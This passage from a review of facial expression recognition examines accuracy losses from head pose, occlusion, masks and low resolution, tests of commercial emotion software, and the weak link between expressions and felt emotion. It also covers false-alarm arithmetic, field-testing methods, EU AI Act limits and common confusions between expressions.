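These losses are small for views that hide half of the face. Faces are nearly symmetrical, so one brow, one eye and half of the mouth are often enough, at least for a strong posed expression and a network trained on all five angles. The network had also seen the same people in training, unless the researchers kept each actor's pictures together when they divided the data. Disgust was the exception, with recall falling from 97.1% in frontal views to 82.5% and 88.5% in the two profiles, perhaps because a wrinkled nose is hard to see from the side. Neutral faces were slightly easier to recognize from the side than from the front.

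For web photographs, the best evidence comes from the turned faces in FER+. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Network | All test faces | Turned more than 30° | Turned more than 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ResNet-18 | 87.60 | 78.11 | 75.50 |
| RAN | 88.55 | 82.23 | 80.40 |
| LANMSFF | 86.96 | 86.92 | 84.68 |
| CERN | 88.17 | 86.84 | 84.83 |
| FG-AGR | 91.09 | 88.38 | 87.52 |
| VTFF | 88.81 | 88.29 | 87.20 |

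The plain network lost 12 points of accuracy when the head was turned more than 45 degrees, while the last four networks lost between two and four. Most of the plain network's loss was therefore avoidable, and the hidden half of the face can't explain that part.

The accuracy lost on turned faces also varies between datasets. RAN scored 86.90% on all RAF-DB test faces, according to Wang, Jian and colleagues, and 85.20% on those turned more than 45 degrees. On AffectNet, the plain ResNet-18 scored about 50% both on all faces and on those turned more than 30 degrees. Errors in the estimated angles make such comparisons less precise, because frontal faces mistakenly counted as turned raise the turned group's score.

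On FER2013, LANMSFF's overall accuracy fell from 70.4% to 66.8% for head poses beyond 45 degrees. Recall fell from 45% to 38% on fear and from 80% to 72% on neutral, but rose from 55% to 59% on sadness. The FER+ figures for rare expressions are too unreliable to use. Recall on disgust was 20% beyond 30 degrees and 100% beyond 45, so there must have been only a handful of disgusted faces.

### How a mostly frontal test set hides the loss

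The overall score on FER+ conceals how badly the plain ResNet-18 did on turned heads. It was right on 87.60% of all test faces and on 78.11% of the 32.6% that were turned more than 30 degrees. Its accuracy *a* on the other 67.4% follows from

0.674 × a + 0.326 × 78.11 = 87.60

which gives 92.2%. Splitting the turned heads at 45 degrees in the same way gives three groups:

| Head angle | Share of test faces | Accuracy |
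|---|---|---|
| Up to 30° | 67.4% | 92.2% |
| 30° to 45° | 15.0% | 81.2% |
| More than 45° | 17.7% | 75.5% |

Accuracy differs by almost 17 points between the first and last groups, but the overall score is less than five points below the score on frontal faces. Suppose a shop mounts a camera above its door and 90% of the faces it records are turned or tilted more than 30 degrees. If the network's accuracy in each group stayed the same, it would be right on 0.10 × 92.2 + 0.90 × 78.1 = 79.5% of them, eight points below its benchmark score.

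The rarer a condition is in a test set, the more easily overall accuracy hides poor performance on it. If profile views made up 2% of the images and a network classified only 40% of them correctly, instead of 92%, its overall accuracy would fall by one percentage point. That is about the margin of sampling error on a test set the size of FER+.

### Covered faces

*Rethinking Occlusion in FER* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested nine networks on RAF-DB test images with artificial patches covering 10%, 20% and 30% of each image. The nine included ORSANet, which the team designed for covered faces.

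| Share of image covered | POSTER++ | ORSANet | Average loss, nine networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.21% | 92.28% | – |
| 10% | 89.52% | 90.51% | 1.7 points |
| 20% | 86.95% | 87.87% | 4.7 points |
| 30% | 82.16% | 84.02% | 8.9 points |

Each further tenth lowered accuracy by more than the one before (1.7, 3.1 and 4.1 points on average). A face contains a lot of redundant evidence, so a network can do without a little of it, but each loss leaves less redundancy to rely on.

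On RAF-DB faces with real occlusions, the same networks scored 3 to 5 points below their overall results, about the same drop as with a 20% patch. By the RAN paper's count, around 40% of these faces wear glasses or masks, and clear glasses hide almost nothing. Because the average includes such lightly covered faces, the loss on faces with a hand over the mouth is probably larger than five points.

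A patch also differs from a real object because it removes pixels, whereas a hand adds skin-coloured edges that a network may mistake for part of the face. Zhai and colleagues therefore collected a new dataset, Occlu-FER, with real obstructions and with other people's faces in the picture. The nine networks' accuracy dropped to between 66% and 68% on it. Occlusion is only part of the reason, because Occlu-FER also has eight categories and only 6,838 training images. Zhai and colleagues call it the first dataset for real occlusion, but RAN had already scored 67.98% in 2019 on a smaller one, FED-RO.

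*EmojiHeroVR* (2024) tested a more extreme case, virtual-reality headsets, which hide the eyes and brows completely. A network trained on AffectNet correctly classified about 82% of selected KDEF photographs. When the researchers covered the eye region in the same photographs to imitate a headset, accuracy fell to 55%.

The researchers then recorded people who wore real headsets and acted out expressions during a game. The AffectNet network scored 35%, and training a second version on AffectNet faces with artificially covered eyes did not improve the score. A network also trained on recordings of headset wearers reached 74.74%.

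The headset was only one cause of the fall from 82% to 35%. The players also had to pose quickly and moved their heads, while the KDEF actors made strong, clear expressions for a still camera. The recovery to 75% is more relevant to how much information is lost when the headset covers part of the face. The lower half of the face evidently still contained enough to identify most of these posed expressions, but the first two networks had not learned to use it.

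### Which expressions suffer when a mask hides the mouth

The pandemic led psychologists to run many experiments on how well people read masked faces. In the first, *Wearing Face Masks Strongly Confuses Counterparts in Reading Emotions* (Carbon, 2020), 41 participants saw 12 faces with six expressions each, with and without a mask. Masks reduced accuracy for happiness, anger, disgust and sadness, but not for fear or neutral expressions. According to *Masked emotions*, participants mistook disgust for anger in almost 40% of cases with the mask and 2% without it.

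Rinck, Primbs and colleagues (2022), in *Face masks impair facial emotion recognition and induce specific emotion confusions*, ran three experiments with photographs of actors and added surprise to the list of emotions. Participants recognised 88% of the uncovered expressions and 68% of the masked ones. Masks impaired recognition of disgust most, followed by fear, surprise, sadness and happiness, and had no significant effect on anger or neutral expressions. A loss of about 20% is typical in the research reviewed by *How facial masks alter the interaction of gaze direction, head orientation*.

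The studies agree about disgust but not about fear. *The effect of face masks on confusion of emotional expressions* found fear the least impaired, while Rinck and colleagues found it the second most impaired. The choice of expressions may partly explain this. Fear and surprise share raised brows and wide eyes, and the mouth helps to tell them apart. Carbon did not include surprise, so wide eyes above a mask could hardly mean anything but fear, whereas Rinck's participants had to choose between the two. A classifier with the usual seven categories must also distinguish them.

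Masks make disgust harder to recognise because they cover its main signs, a wrinkled nose and a raised upper lip. The lowered brows remain visible, but they also occur in anger. *The effects of face coverings, own-ethnicity biases, and attitudes on emotion recognition* likewise found that accuracy was lowest, and fell most, for masked disgust, and cites earlier work in which people recognised disgust and happiness from the lower face.

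Classifiers show similar confusions. In *Automatic facial emotion recognition at the COVID-19 pandemic time*, a network adapted to masked faces was only about 10% less accurate on them than on whole faces. It often labelled disgust as anger and confused anger with fear and sadness. Positive expressions were the easiest to recognize, which the paper attributes to their link with the eye region. Similarly, of the five expressions that people recognized less well in Rinck's experiments, happiness suffered the least. A broad smile raises the cheeks and narrows the eyes, so it remains partly visible above a mask. A mask would probably make a slight smile look neutral, because the smile does not reach that far up the face.

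The mask studies provide only indirect evidence about the effect of covering the eyes. Masks did not significantly impair recognition of anger in Rinck's experiments, so the cues for anger must lie mostly in the brows and eyes, and sunglasses or a headset should impair its recognition most. Recognizing fear also depends heavily on seeing wide eyes and raised brows.

For the networks, the lower part of the face seems to matter more overall. The RAN paper scored different crops of FER+ faces separately. On heads turned more than 30 degrees, a crop of the lower middle part did about as well as the whole face (78.5% against 78.1%), while crops of the upper left and upper right scored 74.3% and 72.2%. But those upper crops also cut off one side of the face, so the missing mouth and chin may not explain the whole difference.

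### Low resolution and blur

When a face about 15 centimetres wide fills an image 48 pixels wide, each pixel covers about three millimetres, so a three-millimetre brow raise moves the brows by only about one pixel. Enlarging the image for the network does not restore the lost detail.

Surveillance cameras often capture faces only a few dozen pixels wide. A camera with a 90-degree view and a picture 1,920 pixels wide covers six metres of width at a distance of three metres, so a face there is 48 pixels wide. At a distance of six metres, it is 24 pixels wide. Faces in AffectNet average 425×425 pixels, although their sizes vary greatly.

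Motion blur has a similar effect. If a person moves their head at 30 centimetres per second during a 1/30-second exposure, every point on the face smears across a centimetre. At three metres from the same camera, this is about three pixels, or as far as the brows move in a strong expression of surprise.

*Feature Super-Resolution Based Facial Expression Recognition for Multi-scale Low-Resolution Faces* (2020) reports that accuracy falls as resolution does. Sharpening small faces with software is risky because many different sharp faces would produce the same blurred one, and the blurred image doesn't show which is correct. *AffectSRNet* (2025) warns that ordinary sharpening methods often distort the expression.

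Networks score around 90% on FER+, whose faces are only 48 pixels wide, but this does not show that low resolution is harmless, because the crowd workers who labelled FER+ judged the same small pictures. If the blur hid a slight frown, they will have labelled the face neutral, and a network that also misses the frown is marked correct. To measure the loss of accuracy, researchers would have to label the sharp originals and test the network on low-resolution copies.

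### Do the losses add up?

Overall accuracy is the share of faces detected multiplied by the classifier's accuracy on those faces, so losses at the two steps compound. If darkness causes the detector to miss 20% of faces and lowers the classifier's accuracy on the rest from 90% to 80%, the system is right on 0.80 × 80% = 64% of all faces.

The combined effect of two conditions on the classifier depends on whether they hide the same evidence. Suppose a network recognises 90% of happy faces from the whole face, 80% from the mouth alone and 75% from the eyes alone. Sunglasses then lower accuracy by 10 points and a mask lowers it by 15. When someone wears both, the eyes and mouth are hidden and accuracy falls to chance, which is about 14% with seven categories. The combined loss is 76 points, compared with 25 if the separate losses were simply added.

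When two conditions hide the same part of the face, together they reduce accuracy by less than the sum of their separate effects. For example, a hand on the left cheek doesn't reduce accuracy further if the head is already turned so that the cheek is out of sight.

The experiments contain hints of both patterns. In the tests by Zhai and colleagues, covering the third tenth of the image lowered accuracy more than twice as much as covering the first, as expected if the spare evidence was running out. Darkness lowered accuracy less on the small grey faces of FER+ than on the larger colour photographs of RAF-DB, perhaps because low resolution had already removed some of the same detail. The two datasets also differ in other ways, so a proper test would apply each condition to the same faces, first separately and then together.

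## How accurate are these systems on people in real settings?

Dupré, Krumhuber and colleagues (2020), in *A performance comparison of eight commercially available automatic classifiers*, tested eight products on 937 short videos of faces. The products identified the expected emotion in 48% to 62% of the videos, compared with 72% for people. All the faces were well lit and looked straight at a still camera, so the products would probably do worse in a shop or a classroom. Field accuracy also depends on how common each expression is in the setting and on what counts as a correct answer.

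### What counts as a correct answer

Measuring accuracy in a real setting requires choosing a standard for what counts as correct, which a benchmark's labels already provide. Suppose a shop assistant smiles at a rude customer and the software outputs "happy". Observers who see only her face would probably agree. So would someone who codes her muscle movements with the Facial Action Coding System, because under the usual rules raised cheeks and lip corners indicate happiness. But the assistant might report that she was annoyed, and by that standard the output would be wrong.

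*Human and machine validation of 14 databases of dynamic facial expressions* (Krumhuber et al., 2020) lists all three standards among the methods dataset makers have used. Observers are the cheapest, but they can only establish how a face looks to others, and they often disagree. Muscle coding is more objective but much slower. *Facial Expression Analysis with AFFDEX and FACET* (Stöckli et al., 2018) estimates that a coder working at one video frame per second would need 24 minutes for each minute of video, after up to 100 hours of training. Electrodes on the skin pick up subtle muscle activity, and *Measuring facial mimicry* used them to check Affdex, one of the eight products. Neither coders nor electrodes can identify an emotion without a rule that links movements to feelings.

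Self-report is the only one of the three that addresses what a person feels, but people may forget, answer politely or feel differently once asked. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, argue that no objective measure can replace it, because heart rate and other bodily signals do not reliably distinguish emotions. Every test therefore compares the face with somebody's judgement. What researchers call accuracy is agreement with that judgement, so a claim of "90% accuracy" means little unless the seller explains who or what the software agreed with.

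### Do faces show what people feel?

Barrett and colleagues set four conditions for reading an emotion from an expression. For anger and scowling, they would be:

- Reliability: people scowl when they are angry.
- Specificity: they rarely scowl when they are not angry.
- Generalisability: both patterns hold across different studies and populations.
- Validity: the people in those studies really were angry.

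The evidence that people reliably make the expression predicted for an emotion is weak. Barrett and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 47 studies with 3,599 participants, in which people made the predicted expression in only 19% of emotional episodes on average, with a range of 15% to 25% depending on the emotion. That is more often than chance, but an observer who relied on the predicted expression would miss about four in five episodes. Studies outside the laboratory also found low rates. Only eight of 55 winning judo fighters showed the broad smile with raised cheeks that psychologists associate with real happiness, and all eight were interacting with someone at the time. In a second group, 25 of 119 winners showed this smile.

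There is even less evidence on specificity, because most studies do not report how often people make an expression without feeling the emotion. Without that rate, nobody can tell how often a scowl indicates anger. Suppose people are angry in 100 of 1,000 moments and scowl in 19 of those. If they also scowl in 5% of the other 900 moments, perhaps from concentration or bright sun, that adds 45 scowls, and only 19 of the 64 scowls (30%) indicate anger. If they scowl in 1% of the other moments, the figure is 19 of 28 (68%).

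Barrett and colleagues conclude that the available technology detects facial movements and that it is premature to use it to decide what people feel.

Some critics dispute how small the link between emotions and their predicted facial expressions is. Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions*, updated an earlier meta-analysis and found that full predicted expressions accompanied 13% of emotional episodes. Counting partial expressions raised the figure to 23%. The intensity of an emotion and the intensity of its expression had an average correlation of 0.30. They concluded that the six basic emotions do not reliably co-occur with their predicted expressions. *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023) argues the opposite from the same numbers, noting that the association is up to 1.5 times the size of the average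 effect in social psychology.

Both sides can be right, because a correlation of 0.30 is good evidence that emotions influence faces but poor evidence of what one person feels. If emotion and expression both follow bell curves, the person with the stronger expression in a pair also has the stronger emotion about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Software that makes decisions about individual employees or students needs a much closer link between expression and emotion than a psychological theory does.

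Other critics argue that six categories of facial expression are too few. In an article published alongside the review, Cowen, Sauter and colleagues claim that people express more than 20 emotions through the face, voice and body together. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* analyzed 45,231 videos of people's reactions and found 12 dimensions of facial expression that differentiated emotional experiences, which supports their view. If they are right, a system that measures a wider range of expression could recover more about feelings than the meta-analyses suggest. But a classifier limited to the usual seven categories would not benefit. Barrett and colleagues also recommend large-scale measurement that includes voice, posture and situation.

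### Posed and spontaneous expressions

People recognise emotions much better from posed faces than from spontaneous ones. Comparisons between datasets exaggerate or hide this difference, because the datasets also differ in their cameras and participants. Cong, Yurdum and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Emotions Are Perceived Differently From Posed and Spontaneous Facial Expressions* by recording the same people both ways. Dutch and Chinese volunteers first described events from their lives in which they had felt each of eight emotions, then posed the same emotions without speaking. Across three studies, 2,408 people judged 1,244 silent clips. In every study, they recognised emotions much better from the posed clips, whether or not they came from the same country as the person shown.

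In one analysis, people did not reliably do better than chance at recognising spontaneous anger, disgust, fear or sadness. Negative emotions were easier to recognise than positive ones when posed, but harder when spontaneous. This is a problem for software meant to detect distress, because annotators cannot supply useful labels for distress if people cannot see it in a face.

Part of the gap comes from how the correct answer was defined. For posed clips it was the emotion the person had tried to show, and for spontaneous clips it was the emotion the person reported feeling. The Dutch volunteers also felt the emotions less strongly while telling their stories than during the original events, with an average intensity of 5.6 out of 10 compared with 8.0. Stronger feelings might have been easier to see. However, the volunteers chose the few seconds that they thought showed each emotion best,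 and footage from a shop camera would not be selected this way.

Even posed expressions vary more than the emotion categories imply. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, actors given detailed scenarios covering 13 emotion categories portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with moderate reliability and specificity. Krumhuber and colleagues found that posed faces were still more prototypical than spontaneous ones across their 14 datasets, and that people identified the emotions in posed faces more accurately but rated those faces as less natural.

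### Tests of commercial software

Dupré and colleagues tested facial expression recognition products on 467 posed videos from one dataset and 470 spontaneous ones from another, which showed students watching film and television scenes chosen to provoke emotions. Each product was limited to six emotion labels, while 14 people did the same task with an added option for "no/other emotion". The products' margins of error are about three points either way.

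| Product | Expected emotion given |
|---|---|
| Facet (Emotient) | 61.9% |
| FaceReader (VicarVision) | 57.3% |
| EmotionRecognition (Neurodata Lab) | 56.8% |
| FaceAnalysis (Visage Technologies) | 55.1% |
| Cognitive Services (Microsoft) | 52.6% |
| Affdex (Affectiva) | 50.5% |
| EmotionalTracking (MorphCast) | 48.6% |
| FaceVideo (CrowdEmotion) | 48.4% |
| People | 72.5% |

The two best products were nearly as accurate as people on the posed videos, but most products did worse on the spontaneous ones. The products' mistakes resembled people's on posed faces but much less so on spontaneous faces, which suggests that the products were using different evidence from people.

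The spontaneous half is a weak test of felt emotion, though. The dataset's makers labelled the videos using their own judgement, not the students' reports. The emotions were also unevenly represented, with 196 happy videos, 13 fearful ones and three angry ones. Labelling every video "happy" would have scored 42%, and three videos are too few to estimate recall for anger.

*Emotion recognition from posed and spontaneous dynamic expressions* reported better results for software: its classifier was more accurate than people on posed expressions and equally accurate on spontaneous ones. The study used a broader range of datasets and tested only one classifier, so the choice of faces and product may explain the disagreement. Neither study shows that software is generally better or worse than people at recognising facial expressions.

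Stöckli and colleagues tested Facet and Affdex on 600 standard photographs of white adults, most of whom had training in posing exact expressions. They then recorded 110 ordinary participants looking at emotional pictures. Dupré and colleagues report that Facet classified 97% of the standard photographs correctly and Affdex 73%. Facet's accuracy fell to 63% on the participants, and *Emotional engagement and perceived empathy in live vs. automated psychological interviews* (2025) reports 55% for Affdex on the same task. Some of these errors may not be misread expressions, because the software's answers were scored against the emotional content of the picture. If a participant looked at a frightening picture and showed no expression, the result still counted as an error.

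Weak expressions cause a similar drop in accuracy. Dupré and colleagues cite a test in which CERT, the predecessor of Facet, recognised 89% of intense, stereotypical expressions but only 21% of subtle ones. People recognised 88% of the intense expressions and 79% of the subtle ones. This may be the most relevant of these comparisons for field use, since most expressions in daily life are closer to subtle than to intense.

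Mollahosseini and colleagues tested Microsoft's service on the web photographs in AffectNet. It correctly labeled 94% of neutral faces and 85% of happy ones, but only 27% of disgusted, 25% of fearful and 4% of contemptuous ones. Its average over all eight categories was 48%, so it must have averaged about 50% on sad, surprised and angry faces. A system that outputs "neutral" whenever it is unsure will produce this pattern. It will also look accurate in an office where most faces are neutral, while missing most of the expressions its buyer wants to detect.

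All of these product tests date from 2020 or earlier, and Facet is no longer sold. Networks have improved since then, so current products may well score higher. However, better networks cannot fully remove the accuracy gap between posed and spontaneous faces, because people are also less accurate on spontaneous ones.

### Classrooms, interviews and events

A field test needs faces from the setting and an independent record of the correct answers. Independent tests of commercial products were scarce in the late 2010s. Stöckli and colleagues found surprisingly few, and Dupré and colleagues noted that most of these tests used posed faces. *Opportunities and Challenges for Using Automatic Human Affect Analysis in Consumer Research* reported that products lacked validation against one another.

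Some recent studies still cite accuracy results from that period. The interview study measured people's emotions with Affdex through a computer's built-in camera, and cited Stöckli's 2018 results to support this choice. *The influence of conscientiousness and context on the emotional response during understanding* (2025) used Affdex to measure learners' joy, confusion and other emotions. It cites earlier validation and a finding that Affdex and Facet did not differ significantly in accuracy on spontaneous expressions, although that finding doesn't show that either product is accurate. Both studies relied on evidence from other people, whose faces, cameras and tasks may have been quite different from those of their own participants.

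Semerikov and Shamoi (2026), in *Event-Level Emotion Recognition in the Wild Using Deep Facial Expression Analysis*, applied a network to 1,658 photographs of an indoor climbing event. The network scored 75% on RAF-DB. For each of the event's four sessions, they averaged its scores over all the faces it found:

| Expression | Average score, four sessions |
|---|---|
| Neutral | 50% to 58% |
| Surprised | 18% to 21% |
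| Sad | 15% to 17% |
| Happy | 2% to 9% |
| Fear | 0.3% to 0.7% |

Semerikov and Shamoi treat the similar results across sessions as a sign that averaging works, and describe the mood as neutral and mildly positive. They had no correct labels for the event, so they could not measure accuracy. If the network mistakes strained faces for sad ones, it will do so in all four sessions, and the average will be stable but wrong. Sadness scored nearly three times as high as happiness, which is hard to reconcile with a positive mood but easy to explain if the network read effort and concentration as sadness. The low scores for fear could mean that climbers were rarely afraid or that the network missed their fear.

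Classroom systems face a further problem because engagement and boredom are not among the usual categories. Many researchers train these systems on DAiSEE, a collection of videos of students in online lessons. Vedantham, Chouti and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Bias*, took 100 images labelled "engaged" and used two existing networks to estimate valence and arousal for each. They expected positive valence, but one network gave an average of −0.02 and the other −0.42, on a scale from −1 to 1. They conclude that many labels are wrong. The networks may also be wrong, since their averages differ so much. A student who is concentrating may also look neutral or stern, so the label could be correct even when the face doesn't show engagement.

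Disagreement also appears when systems analyze more than the face. Larsen and colleagues ran separate models for the face, the voice and the words on the same recorded utterances. The three models gave the same emotion for only 4.18% of utterances and three different emotions for 54%. Three models picking at random from seven emotions would all agree 2% of the time and all differ 61% of the time, so these models agreed only slightly more often than chance. The models came from different developers and did not have identical categories, which lowers agreement. Still, when all three answers differ, at most one can match a single correct label.

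### Why most fear alerts can be false

Suppose a security firm wants an alert whenever a face shows fear. Fear appears in 1% of video frames, the software detects 70% of those, and it raises a false alarm on 3% of the other frames. Out of 10,000 frames:

- 100 show fear, and the software flags 70 of them.
- 9,900 do not, and the software flags 297 of them.

Only 70 of the 367 alerts are right, or 19%. In general, if an expression occurs in a share π of frames, recall is *r* and the false-alarm rate is *f*, the share of alerts that are right (the precision) is:

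precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Even if the software caught every fearful frame, precision would rise only to 25%. Lowering the false-alarm rate would help more. For half of the alerts to be right, the software could raise false alarms on only 0.7% of other frames, and for nine in ten to be right, on only 0.08%.

In the confusion matrix that Mollahosseini and colleagues published for their weighted AlexNet, the network recognised 70.4% of fearful faces. It also labelled as fearful 18.9% of surprised faces, about 6% of sad, disgusted and angry ones, and 1.7% of neutral ones. If all eight categories were equally common, 64% of its "fear" outputs would be right. Suppose instead that a waiting room has 80% neutral faces, 12% happy, 2% sad, 2% surprised and 1% of each of the other four. With the same error rates, 26% of the "fear" outputs would be right. Neutral faces would cause two-thirds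 of the false alarms and surprised faces less than a fifth, even though the network mislabels a much larger share of surprised faces as fearful.

A common remedy is to wait until the software detects fear in several frames in a row. If errors on successive frames were independent, requiring three in a row would cut the false-alarm rate from 3% to 0.003% and raise precision from 19% to 99%, although recall would fall to 34%. But successive frames are nearly identical, so errors can repeat. Waiting doesn't help when the software classifies a person's resting face as fearful, because it will make the same error in frame after frame.

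These figures concern only whether the face shows fear. A person who looks afraid may be joking with a friend, and most frightened people may not show their fear.

### How to test a system for one setting

A buyer can find out how well a system works at a particular counter or on a particular video platform by testing it on a labelled sample of footage from that setting. Published scores cannot establish this. Before collecting any footage, the buyer should write down what the system is supposed to detect. Observers can supply the correct labels if the system is meant to detect how customers look, but if it is meant to detect how they feel, the buyer has to ask the customers soon after the recorded moment.

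The sample should cover every camera, time of day and type of visitor in the proportions the system will encounter. Annotators should also mark the faces that the detector missed. They should not see the software's output, which could influence them. Five or six annotators per clip is reasonable, because the gains from adding more shrank quickly in the ratings by Bryant and colleagues. The report should give the annotators' agreement next to the software's score, because a score of 65% is close to human agreement if people agree on 70% of clips but far below it if they agree on 95%.

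As Microsoft's results show, a single accuracy figure is not enough. The test should report recall and precision for each expression, and separate recall figures for conditions such as dim light, turned heads and masks. Mollahosseini and colleagues repeat earlier advice to report scores for both the natural mix of expressions and a balanced one. The natural mix in the setting matters more to a buyer, and anyone who labels extra examples of rare expressions must weight the results to match it.

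Rare expressions make the sample expensive. The number of images needed to measure a proportion *p* to within a margin *d*, with 95% confidence, is:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

Estimating a recall of about 70% to within five points requires 323 fearful images. If fear occurs in 1% of frames, annotators would have to label more than 32,000 random frames to find them. A margin of ten points requires 81 fearful images, or about 8,100 frames. If the buyer also wants separate figures for four lighting conditions, each condition requires 81 fearful images.

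Sampling the alerts separately saves some of this work. Suppose the software flags 3,670 of 100,000 frames as fearful. Annotators label 300 of the alerts and find that 57 (19%) are correct. They also label 1,000 of the other frames and find three that show fear. Scaled to all 100,000 frames, these results imply that the software detected about 697 fearful frames and missed about 289, for a recall of 71%. The precision estimate of 19% is fairly reliable, with a margin of error of about four points. Recall is much less certain and could lie anywhere between 45% and 92%, because three cases in 1,000 could reflect a true rate anywhere from 0.06% to 0.9%. A few hundred labeled alerts are therefore enough for a buyer who cares mainly about false alarms, but finding out how many cases the system misses requires far more labeling.

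All of these calculations treat the images as independent, but frames of the same person are not independent tests. If each person contributes *m* frames and the errors on two frames of the same person have a correlation ρ, a sample of *n* frames is equivalent to only *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent frames. With 40 frames from each of 50 people and a correlation of 0.3, the 2,000 frames are equivalent to about 157. At 80% accuracy, the margin of error is then ±6.2 points, instead of the ±1.8 calculated from the raw count. Recording more people therefore improves the test much more than recording the same people for longer. If the buyer uses some of the footage to adjust the system, all frames of one person must go either into that part or into the test, or the system will be tested on people whose faces were used to adjust it.

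### Legal limits in the European Union

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has banned systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data such as faces or voices in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. As reasons for concern, the Act's preamble cites the systems' limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability, which correspond to three of the four conditions that Barrett and colleagues set. The ban has no exception for systems that score well, so a good result in a local test would not make it lawful to rate employees' moods in video calls. Under the preamble, software that detects an obvious expression, such as a smile, does not count as emotion recognition unless someone uses it to infer an emotion. Detecting physical states such as pain and fatigue does not count either, so a drowsiness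 alarm for drivers is not covered. The Act treats permitted uses of emotion recognition outside work and education as high-risk and requires whoever uses it to inform the people exposed to it.

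## Which expressions are confused most often, and why?

Classifiers most often confuse fear with surprise and disgust with anger, and they often mistake sad and contemptuous faces for neutral ones. People confuse the same pairs. The expressions in each pair look alike, especially when they are weak. Some labels are also much rarer than others in the training images, which mainly affects the direction of the errors, because a network trained without correction for this imbalance tends to predict the more common label.

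### People and a network on the same AffectNet faces

For the AffectNet images labeled by two annotators, Mollahosseini and colleagues published how often the annotators disagreed on each pair of expressions, along with the confusion matrix of their weighted AlexNet. The table compares some of the largest confusions.

| Label | Mistaken for | By the other annotator | By the network |
|---|---|---|---|
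| Surprise | Fear | 14.0% | 18.9% |
| Fear | Surprise | 15.3% | 13.5% |
| Disgust | Anger | 13.1% | 10.6% |
| Anger | Disgust | 4.4% | 11.1% |
| Sad | Neutral | 11.8% | 13.0% |
| Contempt | Neutral | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Neutral | Contempt | 5.3% | 10.9% |
| Contempt | Happy | 7.5% | 13.1% |
| Happy | Contempt | 3.0% | 12.2% |

The annotators had three options that the network lacked. Rescaling their percentages to the eight shared expressions doesn't change the pattern, though it raises the rate of surprise labeled as fear to 15.4% and of happy labeled as contempt to 3.2%.

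Across the 56 possible confusions among eight categories, the annotators' and the network's confusion rates have a correlation of 0.80. Some of that similarity comes from the training labels, which the same team made, so the network could have learned the team's labeling habits. The correlation therefore doesn't prove that the network and the annotators have trouble with the same faces for the same reasons.

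### Why the network labelled happy faces as contempt

The network labelled happy faces as contempt four times as often as the second annotator did. Most of that difference comes from how Mollahosseini and colleagues weighted the training errors.

AffectNet has 146,198 happy faces and 5,135 contemptuous ones, a ratio of about 28 to 1. Suppose a network is penalized 28 times as heavily for an error on a contemptuous face as for an error on a happy one. When choosing between these two labels, it should then output "contempt" whenever the chance of that label exceeds 1 in 29, or 3.4%. The second annotator chose contempt for 3.0% of happy faces, so even an average smile is close to the threshold, and a slightly crooked one could easily exceed it.

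The F1 scores for contempt support this explanation. The natural test set has about eleven happy faces for every contemptuous one, so a network that often mistakes happiness for contempt will score much lower on it than on a balanced set. The weighted network scored 0.27 on the natural set and 0.59 on the balanced one, while the plain network scored 0.08 on both. Allowing for rounding, the plain network could have labelled at most about 2% of happy faces as contempt, so weighting accounts for roughly ten of the 12.2 points.

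Weighting should also have made the network less likely to mistake contempt for happiness or neutral, but the network still made both errors more often than the annotators did, so it was evidently worse than they were at recognising contempt. Inconsistent labelling may be part of the reason, because some of AffectNet's annotators seem to have used "contempt" much more freely than others.

It is unclear how the method weights categories. The paper's formula gives larger weights to common categories, while the text describes larger penalties for rare ones, and the results fit the description in the text.

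### The same pairs in other datasets

Barsoum and colleagues trained their FER+ network without any weighting for rare expressions. Its errors were very lopsided:

| Rarer expression | More common expression | Rarer mistaken for more common | More common mistaken for rarer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust | Anger | 57.9% | 0.7% |
| Contempt | Neutral | 54.2% | 0.0% |
| Fear | Surprise | 29.4% | 1.4% |
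| Sadness | Neutral | 23.2% | 5.0% |

The first two rows are based on only 19 disgusted and 24 contemptuous faces. The network mistook 11 of the 19 disgusted faces for angry ones, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. The figures for fear (92 faces) and sadness (418) are more reliable.

Singh and Pakrashi found the same pairs in the FER+ annotators' votes. When most annotators called a face sad or contemptuous, the second most common vote tended to be neutral. Singh and Pakrashi also trained eight networks, which disagreed with one another on largely the same pairs. As the DFEW results showed, a network's wrong answer also often matches a minority vote on the same clip.

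Fear is the weakest category on FER2013. The table gives precision and recall for two recent networks, the one in *Facial Emotion Recognition on FER-2013 using an EfficientNetB2-Based Approach* (68.8% accuracy) and *InsideOut* (2025, 62.8% accuracy).

| Expression | EfficientNetB2: precision | Recall | InsideOut: precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 89% | 88% | 88% | 79% |
| Surprise | 77% | 82% | 67% | 87% |
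| Disgust | 55% | 70% | 36% | 73% |
| Sad | 58% | 56% | 55% | 42% |
| Fear | 57% | 42% | 54% | 34% |

Both networks confused fear, sadness and neutral with one another, and the EfficientNetB2 network also confused fear with surprise. InsideOut predicted "disgust" about twice as often as the label occurred. This was a side effect of weighting, as with contempt on AffectNet.

Other recent results show the same pattern. In *MindMirror* (2026), the network made 52 errors on 500 disgusted, fearful and surprised faces. It mistook fear for surprise 14 times, surprise for fear 7 times and disgust for anger 10 times. *FIELDS* (2025), a paper on reconstructing the shape of a face from a photograph, reports that several methods mostly confused fear with surprise and anger with disgust on AffectNet, and rarely confused happy faces with negative ones.

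Wu and colleagues compared seven networks on five datasets. The networks often confused fear with surprise and sadness on AffectNet, RAF-DB and FER+, and disgust with anger on AffectNet. On two harder datasets, SFEW, which consists of film stills, and AFFW-FER, they mistook fear for neutral or sadness more often than for surprise.

General models for images and text have particular trouble with contempt. *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 of them on four datasets. Six scored zero on contempt, and the best, Gemini-2.5-Pro, scored 20%. More than half scored over 80% on happiness. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to how rarely some expressions occur in the models' training data, but did not test that explanation.

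### The hardest category depends on the test set

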